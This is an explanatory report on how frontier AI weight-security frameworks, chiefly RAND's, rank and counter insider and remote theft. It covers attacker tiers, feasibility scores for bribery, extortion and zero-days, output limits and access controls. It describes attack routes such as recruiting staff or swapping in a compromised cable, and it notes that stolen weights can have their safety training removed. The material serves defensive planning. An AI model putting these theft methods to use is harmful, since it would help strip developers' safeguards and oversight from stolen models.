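# How security frameworks for frontier AI model weights rank and counter insider threats

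## Model weights, insiders and three ways to rank a threat

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Most of the companies that train them keep the finished models on servers they control, and since 2024 research institutes, developers and lawmakers have written frameworks for protecting those models from theft. A typical framework describes the attackers a developer should expect, sorts protections into increasingly strict levels, and matches each level to a kind of attacker or a degree of danger. The attackers include people who break in over the internet, people who already have staff access, and outsiders who work through someone with that access.

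Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). Google DeepMind added recommended security levels to its framework in February 2025, with *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard took effect in May 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's frontier AI law followed later that year. Two documents extended RAND's scheme in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), appeared in March, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), appeared in July.

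### What a thief gets

To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored as a file, which RAND puts in the terabytes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. RAND also cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

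A weight file is worth stealing because building a model costs so much more than running one. A rival who wants to build an equivalent model needs the computing power, data and research methods that went into the original. A thief with the weights needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation that uses the weights, but may be able to work that out from the weights themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, which can be used at once, with a stolen research idea, which helps only someone with the engineers and hardware to act on it.

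A thief can also run a stolen model without the developer watching. Customers normally reach a closed model through an app or a programming interface, so every request passes through the developer's machines, where the developer can filter requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts and fix problems for everybody at once. A stolen copy comes with none of these controls. The weights do contain one safeguard, the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train them further. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious users of open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) can undo the safety training or retrain the model for harmful work, and they expect stolen closed models to carry similar risks. Closed models are also more capable on average, and a thief has no reputation or customers to lose. Google DeepMind likewise argues for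 guarding weights because whoever has them can remove most safeguards.

The developer also cannot get the weights back in any useful sense. The theft makes a copy, and recovering one copy does not remove the others. A hosting site can take a file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can put it up somewhere else.

RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly; it cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are consistent if a leak doesn't count as a theft. Either way, there are too few known weight thefts to compare how many began with an employee and how many with a hacker. Rankings of the two threats therefore rely on expert judgement and on cases of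 espionage and intrusion from other fields.

### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines insiders broadly. Its *Insider Threat Mitigation* counts everyone who "has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That includes former employees and, because knowledge is enough, people who have never had a login. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* adds contractors and vendors. Frameworks for model weights often use narrower definitions, which differ from one another, so it helps to group insiders by whom they are working for.

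A rogue insider works for nobody else. CISA's examples include employees who want to get even after a missed promotion or a dismissal, and others who take proprietary data in the false hope that it will advance their careers. Conviction can do it too. (When CISA revised its guide for employers in September 2026, the new material covered involuntary departures as well as AI and remote work, as Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports.)

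A recruited insider acts for an outside party. Money is the familiar inducement, and Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said his motive was purely financial. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and her recruiters relied on her objections to American policy in Central America. RAND points out that recruiters can hide that they are recruiting, which people without experience of espionage tend to miss. An employee who would refuse to help a foreign spy might therefore help one unknowingly. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear from what appears to be a group trying to slow it down, and someone else might be paid to try a demo product and never learn what the demo did.

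Coercion is recruitment by threat, made against either the employee or their relatives. A recruiter who has no leverage over an employee can create it. RAND describes how a recruiter asks for a small improper favour, such as copying a single file, and presents it as trivial, then threatens to expose the employee unless they do more. Someone recruited by friendly means can therefore become a coerced insider within days.

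A placed insider was already working for the outside party when the developer hired them. Placing an insider costs more than bribing an employee, but the access is more reliable. A state can also train candidates long before it picks a target, because many employers look for similar qualifications. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists recruitment of insiders and deceptive remote hiring among the ways states are seeking American AI technology. It calls the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient against these methods.

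These distinctions matter because different kinds of insider call for different defences. Vetting at hiring is aimed at the placed insider and can do very little about someone who was honest when hired but was recruited later. Other measures work regardless of motive. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights stops a lone insider whether they act out of greed, under blackmail or for a second employer.

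Careless employees are a separate category because they intend no harm. They reuse passwords or leave storage folders publicly accessible. CISA's definition covers unintentional harm, and RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people without malice, but RAND's catalogue of attacks lists their mistakes under technical headings such as exposed passwords and faulty configuration. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through one access token that gave wider permissions than intended. The weights of a GPT-4-sized model would probably take up less space than that.

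The hardest case to classify is the outsider who logs in as an employee. In the breach of the password-manager company LastPass, attackers got into an employee's home computer through a flaw in a media program, recorded the employee's keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. The employee was a victim, but the company's servers received a valid password for a real account, much as they would have if the employee had stolen the material. RAND notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who can masquerade as insiders. This is true of limits on what an account may do, but not of vetting or other measures that depend on the character of the account's owner. A framework that excludes "insiders" may therefore still cover an outsider with a stolen login.

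### Remote intrusion, and thefts that mix the routes

Remote intrusion means breaking into systems over a network without help from an insider. A remote attacker starts in a worse position than an employee. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), external attackers must get past a company's security perimeter, while insiders begin with legitimate credentials and some familiarity with the systems. But a remote attacker can work from another country, try many companies, and run much less risk of arrest.

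Attackers can get past the perimeter with a zero-day, a flaw in software or hardware that its maker does not yet know about. Installing updates promptly does not protect users against it, because the maker has not had a chance to fix it. In 2024 RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A 2017 RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outside party discovering it.

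The number of zero-days an attacker has matters a good deal. Someone with two may get through two layers of defence and stop at a third, whereas someone with fifty can probably get through every layer. But many intrusions need none. In the LastPass case, a fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years, but the employee's computer didn't have the update.

A single theft can combine an insider with a remote intrusion. For example, hackers might pay an employee to swap a colleague's charging cable for one they supply. RAND mentions cables on sale for $180 that contain a hidden chip and give an attacker remote control of the device. The hackers could then take over the colleague's laptop from abroad, use a zero-day to reach the servers that hold the weights, and send the file out in small pieces over several weeks. They would do nearly all the work, but they couldn't start without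 the swapped cable. The employee would never touch the weights and might not know what they are.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that struck Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly relied on a person inside the plant as well as on hacking. It used at least four zero-days. According to a 2019 Yahoo News report that RAND cites, its planners also set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz, where he plugged in a USB device.

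Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a real campaign will typically chain together several attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the target. A framework that rates vectors one at a time would list the cable plot partly under bribery and partly under software flaws, and neither entry would show the danger of the whole operation. A developer may be able to stop the plot by blocking either the bribe or the zero-day.

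### Three senses of "rank"

Statements of the form "this framework ranks insiders below hackers" can mean three quite different things.

A ranking can measure feasibility, meaning how likely an attack is to succeed. RAND asked experts to score each attack vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each tier of attacker. Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, so it leaves out how often attackers try. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker directly closer to the weights, even if more steps must follow. RAND points out that repeating an attack raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A bribe that would work one time in three, but that few people dare to offer, could lead to fewer stolen models than a remote attack that works one time in a hundred and runs every night.

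Frameworks can rank insider threats by starting level, meaning the lowest level of protection that includes defences against insiders. In RAND's scheme, feasibility affects the starting level only through a threshold. A defence against a given attack vector enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. An attack that barely clears the threshold can therefore have the same starting level as one that clears it easily.

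RAND says it puts insiders in the same tier as cybercrime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. This reasoning is about the cost of protection, and it would hold even if one group were ten times as dangerous as the other.

A ranking can also be about scope, meaning whether a framework aims to protect against a given kind of insider at all. Its writers may exclude a threat because they think it is remote, serious but too expensive to stop, or outside their subject. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) excludes most outside hackers for the last of these reasons. It concerns what can go wrong with models inside the company that made them, so it covers insiders who copy the weights, but covers outside hackers only if they collude with staff. This exclusion does not imply that hackers are harmless.

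The same caution applies when insiders are the ones left out. RAND's second security level covers professional opportunists from outside the company. The report leaves insiders out of this level's threat model (the list of attackers it is meant to withstand), while noting that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A ranking by scope would therefore omit insiders at the second level, and a ranking by starting level would place them at the third, but a ranking by danger would put them near the top for a company that has reached only the second level.

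These rankings are consistent with each other. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, so a company that has shut out the opportunists is, almost by definition, exposed mainly to the attackers it has not yet defended against. But a threat's rank in one sense doesn't establish its rank in another. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves certain insiders out of scope, which shows what the company undertook to defend against. Whether those insiders are unlikely to steal a model is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

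## RAND's attacker tiers and its scores for insider and remote attacks

RAND's feasibility scores are expert estimates, so they depend a good deal on whom RAND asked and how. Sella Nevo of RAND led the work on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which took more than a year. The team interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). They included eight information security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government officials who specialised in information security, six experts from the security industry, and four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Only the remaining two specialised in insider threats, compared with 20 in information security, though some of the officials may have known a lot about espionage.

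The team drew up its list of attack vectors from published sources and the experts' suggestions. It kept a vector if it found a real attack using it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

Experts first gave their own estimates. RAND combined these into tentative scores and sent them back for comment, and the experts then debated the results at in-person workshops. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the estimates they thought wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. An expert who didn't comment on the bribery score, for example, may have agreed with it or may have had nothing to say about bribery. Some experts offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published figures are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than mathematical averages.

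RAND overrode the experts when the evidence contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out several times. This rule is sensible, but a few known cases can only show that an attack is possible, not whether it works one time in ten or six times in ten.

### Five tiers of attacker

RAND's tiers classify operations, so one group's attacks can fall into different tiers. A capable hacker group's operation is OC2 when the group attacks many companies at once with little effort, and OC3 when it commits serious resources to attacking one company. Each tier has a rough upper limit on the people, time and money an operation can use.

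| Tier | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC3 | Insider threats | No figure; far fewer resources, but significant access | No figure | No figure |
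| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

OC4 operations use professionals in fields such as hacking, physical break-ins and human intelligence (recruiting and handling people as sources). They can also draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

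OC3 is unusual because it combines two kinds of attacker who have little in common. RAND's examples include famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Its example of an insider is a senior member of the developer's research team, who may know nothing about hacking but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND says it groups the two kinds because they cost a similar amount to defend against. When Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether they also pose a similar level of threat, Nevo said yes, but talked only about defence when explaining why. A developer needs further barriers against both, because a criminal group with a zero-day gets through the first barrier and an employee starts behind it.

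RAND acknowledges that the overlap is only partial. Prompt software updates help against a gang in another country but not against a researcher who has permission to read the weights, while background checks on staff help only against the researcher. A developer that wants to withstand everyone in OC3 therefore needs both sets of defences.

Insiders also fit awkwardly on a single scale. RAND describes its tiers as monotonic, meaning each one includes all the capacities of the tiers below it. This is easier to accept for money and skill than for access, because an intelligence agency with $10 million does not automatically have a senior researcher's access. It must recruit a researcher, place one, or steal a researcher's login. RAND concedes that a single scale is a simplification and invites readers to adjust for the attackers that concern them.

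### Where insiders appear among the 38 attack vectors

RAND divides its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. The largest is unauthorised physical access, with seven vectors that range from USB sticks left in a car park to a military takeover. Human intelligence and attacks specific to AI systems have five each. Running unauthorised code, stealing or abusing credentials, and undermining the access control system have four each. Getting around the main security system, unusual routes into data or networks, and the supply chain have three each.

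"Bribes and cooperation" covers paying or persuading an employee, and working with one who already has a grievance or a cause. RAND's examples include two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes. "Extortion" is coercion by threat. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them.

"Candidate placement" is RAND's term for getting a placed insider hired. Most of the best-known cases come from government, but RAND also cites Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China.

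The other two vectors target the company as a whole. In an "organizational leverage attack", an outsider gains a financial or legal hold over the developer, perhaps through an investment that looked innocent at the time. The investor might then promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, and the developer may never realise that anything is wrong. In "organizationally approved access", some or all of the company's leaders knowingly let the outsider in, often secretly and for money. Neither attack requires a disloyal engineer, and monitoring engineers more closely would do little to stop an arrangement that executives had approved.

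Recruiters' false identities and tailored stories make employees more likely to agree and protect the recruiter if an employee reports the approach. An employee approached by someone posing as a campaigner for openness can describe only the invented campaigner, whereas reporting an open bribe implicates whoever offered it. Recruiters often make contact through professional relationships, at conferences or online, with an attractive business or academic proposal.

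All five human intelligence vectors involve an outside party. A rogue insider, who acts alone, therefore appears in RAND's scheme mainly as a type of attacker in OC3, while recruited and placed insiders appear as methods attackers can use. No vector covers an employee who has permission to read the weights and copies them for their own reasons, so the table doesn't give a feasibility score for this simplest form of insider theft. RAND does say that insider threats span many categories, and such an employee might use vectors from other categories, such as finding a poorly guarded backup copy or extending their own permissions.

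The two leaks that RAND counts show that model weights can leak without a hacker or a spy. In both cases, the person responsible had legitimate access and apparently no recruiter. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had given its 2023 model to almost anyone who asked, and that, as far as he knew, someone who had the weights put them online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Nevo did not regard either leak as a serious security failure, because the companies had been relaxed about who held the models. The leaks are therefore poor evidence about a developer that is trying hard to keep its weights.

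### The scores

Each score from 1 to 5 stands for a range of probabilities that an attack will succeed. A 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The table below gives RAND's 2024 scores for all five human intelligence vectors and for seven vectors that an attacker can usually carry out remotely.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
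|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human intelligence** | | | | | |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that company leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Mostly remote** | | | | | |
| Flaws with a patch the target has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
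| Known flaws without a complete patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Remote attacks look far more promising for amateurs and opportunists. RAND gives a lone professional a 4 both for exploiting a flaw the target has neglected to patch and for social engineering, which in its list mostly means tricking people through fake messages. It gives the same attacker a 1 for every human intelligence vector.

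The gap largely closes at OC3. The score for bribery and extortion rises from 1 to 4, level with individual zero-days and unpatched software and above known flaws that have no complete patch. No other vector in RAND's full table rises by three points between neighbouring tiers. Only social engineering and expanding illegitimate access (using a first foothold to gain wider permissions) score higher at OC3, and social engineering depends on an employee's mistake.

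RAND does not explain the jump. The criminal team it describes at OC3 consists of information security professionals, with no recruiters, although a million dollars would pay for a substantial bribe. The tier also includes disgruntled employees, who need little persuading. Either the money or the grievances could account for a 4. A developer should worry about who might approach its staff if the money matters most, or about how it treats them if the grievances do.

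The low scores for extortion at OC1 and OC2 seem at odds with RAND's remark about minor criminals and stabbings. RAND's definition of success probably explains this. Each score combines whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. A hobbyist could probably find an engineer's address, but few would turn up there with a knife. The score of 1 may therefore reflect reluctance more than inability, and if so, it would understate the threat from an unusually ruthless amateur.

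Placement and organizational leverage score 1 until OC4. Under RAND's threshold rule, defences against them would start at SL4, one level later than defences against bribery. In its text, RAND counts eight vectors that are out of reach below OC4 but feasible above it. The scores in its table give nine, including these two. At OC5, every human intelligence vector scores 5. The only other category where this is true is running unauthorised code, which includes the zero-days.

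RAND's ratings of how feasible insider attacks are compared with hacking therefore depend on the attacker. Insider attacks are rated much less feasible for weak attackers, roughly equal for criminal groups if the method is bribery or extortion, and slightly less feasible than the best remote methods for ordinary state operations. For a state's top priorities, the scores are the same, but there could still be a difference because a 5 covers everything from 81 percent to near certainty.

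### What the scores can bear

RAND's scores assume that the victim has ordinary security, roughly what RAND lists for SL1, its lowest security level. When a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. A frontier developer with better security should do better than the scores imply, but not necessarily by the same amount against every attack. If it installs patches quickly and requires phishing-resistant logins, several of the remote scores should fall, while the score for bribing an engineer would hardly change. An insider attack could then score far higher than a remote attack, even if both score 4 against the average company.

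It is also unclear which attacker a score describes. The note under the table refers to a "single arbitrary actor" from the tier, but in the accompanying explanation RAND says that the scores represent whichever actor in the tier is most capable of each attack. The two readings differ most at OC3. Under the second, the 4 for zero-days presumably describes a criminal syndicate, while a 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems might describe an employee with a badge. No real attacker need have every score in the column. The OC3 column is therefore not a profile of a disgruntled researcher, who would do much worse than a syndicate on some rows and much better on others.

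Because "success" means only progress towards the weights, an attack can score high even when theft is unlikely. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 60 to 80 percent chance of success, the whole plan has a 22 to 51 percent chance. The number of steps can differ greatly between routes. A bribed engineer who can read the weights might complete the theft alone, but a bribed receptionist provides little more than entry to the building, and a zero-day on an office laptop may be only the first of several steps. A developer therefore can't tell from equal scores for bribery and zero-days which one leaves the attacker closer to the weights.

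Repeated attempts can make an attack that RAND's experts thought would probably fail likely to succeed. A vector with a score of 2 has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. If an attacker tries it five times and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail at the lower end is about 33 percent (0.8^5), so the chance of at least one success is about 67 percent. At the upper end, the chance of at least one success is about 92 percent.

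RAND describes attacks with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but the score covers chances of success up to 20 percent. If an attack has a 15 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption, and it suits some attack vectors better than others. If a company has patched a flaw, an attacker who tries it five times can fail every time for the same reason. RAND's probability partly reflects uncertainty about whether the target has the weakness at all, and repeating the attack on one target doesn't change whether it does. Approaching a second engineer after the first has refused is closer to an independent attempt because employees differ, although the first may have warned the second.

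Nevo used a similar calculation, from the defender's side, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. If 50 employees can read the full weights, and their chief executive is 98 percent confident that each would never steal the file, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With ten such employees, the chance would be about 18 percent. The 98 percent is an illustration, and Nevo offered no evidence that two in a hundred trusted researchers would steal a model. The example does show that a developer can reduce its insider risk considerably by giving fewer people access, even if nobody becomes more trustworthy.

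Remote attackers can also try far more often than anyone recruiting engineers could. RAND mentions a service that sold phishing campaigns for $400 a month, included a way around ordinary two-factor authentication, and supported tens of thousands of messages a month. RAND's experts disagreed even more about how often attackers use each method than about whether it works.

The scores are also out of date, probably more so for remote attacks. RAND marked social engineering, password guessing and all the AI-specific vectors as liable to change very rapidly, but not human intelligence. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI systems available in April 2026 had made offensive hacking much more accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants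 with AI assistance had mostly struggled, and the assistance made no statistically significant difference. The change matters most for OC1 and OC2, whose scores depend on what one person of limited means can do. If their remote scores should now be higher, hacking's advantage over bribery for weak attackers is larger than it was in 2024.

### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about the numbers

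The experts largely agreed about running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, defeating access controls and getting around the main security system. These familiar digital security problems include most of the remote vectors in the table, although opinions on zero-days at scale differed widely. Human intelligence, which includes bribery, was among the categories that, in RAND's words, "received very varied responses". The 4 for bribery at OC3 is therefore less reliable than the 4 for an individual zero-day beside it, but the table prints both in the same way, with no range and no indication of how many people commented.

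Across all the vectors, opinions also diverged more about strong attackers than about weak ones, because defenders have less evidence about strong attackers. According to Nevo, defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year and have a good idea of what these attackers can do. They see fewer OC3 attacks, and Nevo described "huge uncertainty" above that level. A few experts believed that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, which Nevo thought known breaches had disproved. Others believed that nothing physically possible would stop them, which Nevo thought slightly overstated. The least reliable figures in the comparison are therefore those for states that recruit or plant insiders, because experts disagree about that method and defenders have observed few attacks by such states.

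Documented cases can't settle the dispute. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they know of, so a tally of publicly known operations would make such attacks look rarer and harder than they are. Public espionage cases also mostly involve people who agreed to spy, and estimating how often bribes work would require knowing how many people refused them.

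The experts disagreed much less about the general danger. RAND reports "an emerging point of consensus" that insider threats are feasible and a significant source of risk, and that developers should put significant effort into reducing them. This judgement covers all insiders, including those whose actions fall outside the human intelligence category. It is compatible with the scattered scores, since an expert who gives a syndicate's bribe a 30 percent chance of success and one who gives it 70 percent can both conclude that the developer should prepare for it. RAND (2024) accordingly included insider threat programmes in a list of eight urgent priorities for frontier developers, along with reducing the number of people who can access the weights.

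## What RAND's security levels require against insiders

RAND pairs each security level with a tier of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, at SL2 most professional opportunists, at SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that a system at that level "could plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

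These definitions are goals. For each level, RAND also provides a benchmark, a list of the concrete measures it estimates a system would need at minimum. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the benchmarks contain 167 measures in total. The benchmarks are not a compliance standard, and a developer can pursue a level's goal by other means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that adopted the goals but not the benchmarks.

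### From a score to a level

Under its threshold rule, RAND first requires a security measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it counters. Attackers first score above 1 on bribery at OC3, so defences against it begin at SL3. For placing a trained candidate, they first score above 1 at OC4, so defences should begin at SL4.

Besides applying this rule, RAND considered how measures interact and whether a system needs several layers of defence, and it revised the benchmarks over several rounds with its experts. The table compares the rule's result with the benchmarks for the five human intelligence vectors.

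| Attack vector | Weakest tier scoring above 1 | Level under the rule | Where the main defences appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | OC3 | SL3 | SL3: insider threat programme and limits on access |
| Threatening an employee | OC3 | SL3 | SL3: limits on access; SL5: personal protection |
| Placing a trained candidate | OC4 | SL4 | SL3: background checks; SL4: stricter vetting |
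| Gaining leverage over the company | OC4 | SL4 | SL4: vetting of investors |
| Access that company leaders approve | OC3 | SL3 | SL3: no third-party services; SL4: reporting to outside authorities |

The clearest departure is extortion, which has the same scores as bribery, but the measure that makes staff harder to threaten doesn't appear until SL5. At SL3, a developer limits what a threatened engineer can take and trains staff to recognise an approach, but doesn't protect the engineer at home. RAND doesn't explain the delay, but the reason may be the expense of bodyguards for everyone who handles sensitive material.

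Background checks appear at SL3, one level earlier than the score for planted candidates implies. This may still fit the rule, which puts defences against bribery at SL3, because a check can also reveal debts or past thefts that bear on the risk of bribery. A developer at SL3 therefore has some protection against planted candidates, though not necessarily enough to stop a state that has trained one for years.

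Deals made by the company's own leaders are harder to counter. At SL3, employees can report any security risk to the leadership, but this helps little if the leadership arranged the deal. SL4 is the first level where RAND asks for clear instructions on whom to contact outside the company about suspicious access, for example the FBI when a senior official is involved.

### Why SL2 leaves insiders out

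RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". SL2 is meant to stop OC2 operations, which by definition have no existing access to the organisation, so a system can meet SL2's goal without protecting the weights from employees.

Some SL2 measures constrain staff. The developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and either blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches its network for them. Employees must authenticate with a hardware security key for each sensitive action or at short intervals, such as every 60 seconds. The developer records their actions in a log that nobody can edit.

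These measures would not stop an engineer on the model's development team from stealing the weights. SL2 allows the full relevant team to access sensitive assets, so the engineer already has a key and permission to use it. The prospect of an investigation might deter the theft, but the log would help investigators only after the weights were gone. A developer can therefore truthfully report SL2 without claiming that it can stop theft by its own staff.

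In 2024 even the basic controls were incomplete. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that AI companies had not yet fully centralised their copies of the weights, and that hundreds of people had access to them even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

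### SL3: staff can use the weights but not read them

At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, either because they work for the company or have a zero-day. Its main response is to stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. Staff instead use one of three kinds of interface, though a security team may add others or reject some.

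One option is a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed and that keep the weights on the server. Customers already use one when they send text to a model and receive text back. For researchers who want to train a model further, RAND suggests two more. One runs the researcher's inputs forward through the model and returns the results from its last layer. The other takes gradients that the researcher supplies for that layer, which indicate how its results should change, and works backwards to return the corresponding gradients for the inputs.

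Such functions are hard to review because unsafe ones can look harmless. If a function returns a single weight on request, an employee can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. RAND warns that a function that lets users choose their own measure of the model's error can also leak the weights.

Another option gives researchers more freedom by letting them upload any code they like to a secure server, which runs it. The code can read every weight, but the server returns the results through a channel that strictly limits output.

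For work that needs unlimited output, researchers can go to an isolated room. Its computers have no network connection and no working external ports, and nobody may bring electronic devices in or take them out. This protects the weights only because people can't carry much information in their heads or on paper. RAND considers the approach promising but expensive and difficult to scale, and warns that hidden devices may become harder to detect. It also says that many current workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), fit none of the three options because they give the user full access.

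RAND caps the number of people with each kind of access and sets lower caps for more dangerous access. Up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. RAND gives no calculation for these numbers. Permissions expire unless the developer renews them.

The 20 people who can copy the full weights need approval for each copy from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people, and RAND stresses that no emergency override or other route may bypass this rule.

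Nevo's illustrative figure of 98 percent confidence in each employee shows how much multi-party authorization can help. If each of 20 employees independently has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 33 percent. The chance that at least two are is only about 6 percent, and those two would still have to find each other and get past any honest person whose approval they needed. The assumption of independence is too optimistic if one recruiter approaches several employees or a shared grievance spreads through a team.

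All these restrictions also hinder remote intruders. A hacker who steals a researcher's login gets only the researcher's narrow interface, and one who submits malicious code from the researcher's laptop still needs a second person's approval. But a hacker with a suitable zero-day exploit might take over the server and bypass the interface. RAND therefore asks for two independent security layers at SL3, each of which should protect the weights even if everything else has failed.

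### Screening, reporting and testing at SL3

Measures that depend on judging people work only against insiders. Under RAND's insider threat programme, a developer runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or any sensitive system. Repeated screening may catch people recruited by an attacker after they were hired. The developer also tells staff that it monitors interactions with the weights and warns them of the consequences of a breach. RAND suggests having staff sign a statement about this, which appears to improve compliance.

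Colleagues may notice warning signs that screening misses. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. Nevo went further, telling Rodriguez and Harris that some people usually suspect an insider, but the study's figure is less than half and covers only insiders who were caught. The study also can't show how many honest employees would arouse the same suspicions.

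To test the defences, the developer hires an elite outside team, gives it an employee's login and the system's design and code, and asks it to steal the weights. The test shows what a disloyal employee could do and, equally, what hackers could do after breaking into an employee's account, because both start with the same access.

The developer may also set traps, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to visit. Anyone who opens the file triggers an alarm. Most employees should not know where the traps are. RAND includes traps in the benchmark but notes that many experts think they don't work.

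### How long an output limit delays a thief

An output limit works because weights take up so much space. A model that occupies 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight would occupy 250 gigabytes at 4 bits and still perform decently, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take the smaller version.

RAND suggests that the rate-limited server's total yearly output might stay below 1 percent of the model's size. It also gives as examples a channel that carries 400 kilobytes an hour, a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, and a maximum of 50 accounts with quotas. The table shows how long a thief using the whole allowance would need to remove 250 GB, and includes the limits from the two higher levels.

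| Limit | Output per month | Time to remove 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: one channel at 400 kilobytes an hour | 0.29 GB | 71 years |
| SL3: one researcher's quota | 1 GB | 21 years |
| SL3: 50 researchers' quotas combined | 50 GB | 5 months |
| SL3: total output at 1 percent of model size a year | 0.83 GB | 25 years |
| SL4: total output at 5 percent of model size a year | 4.2 GB | 5 years |
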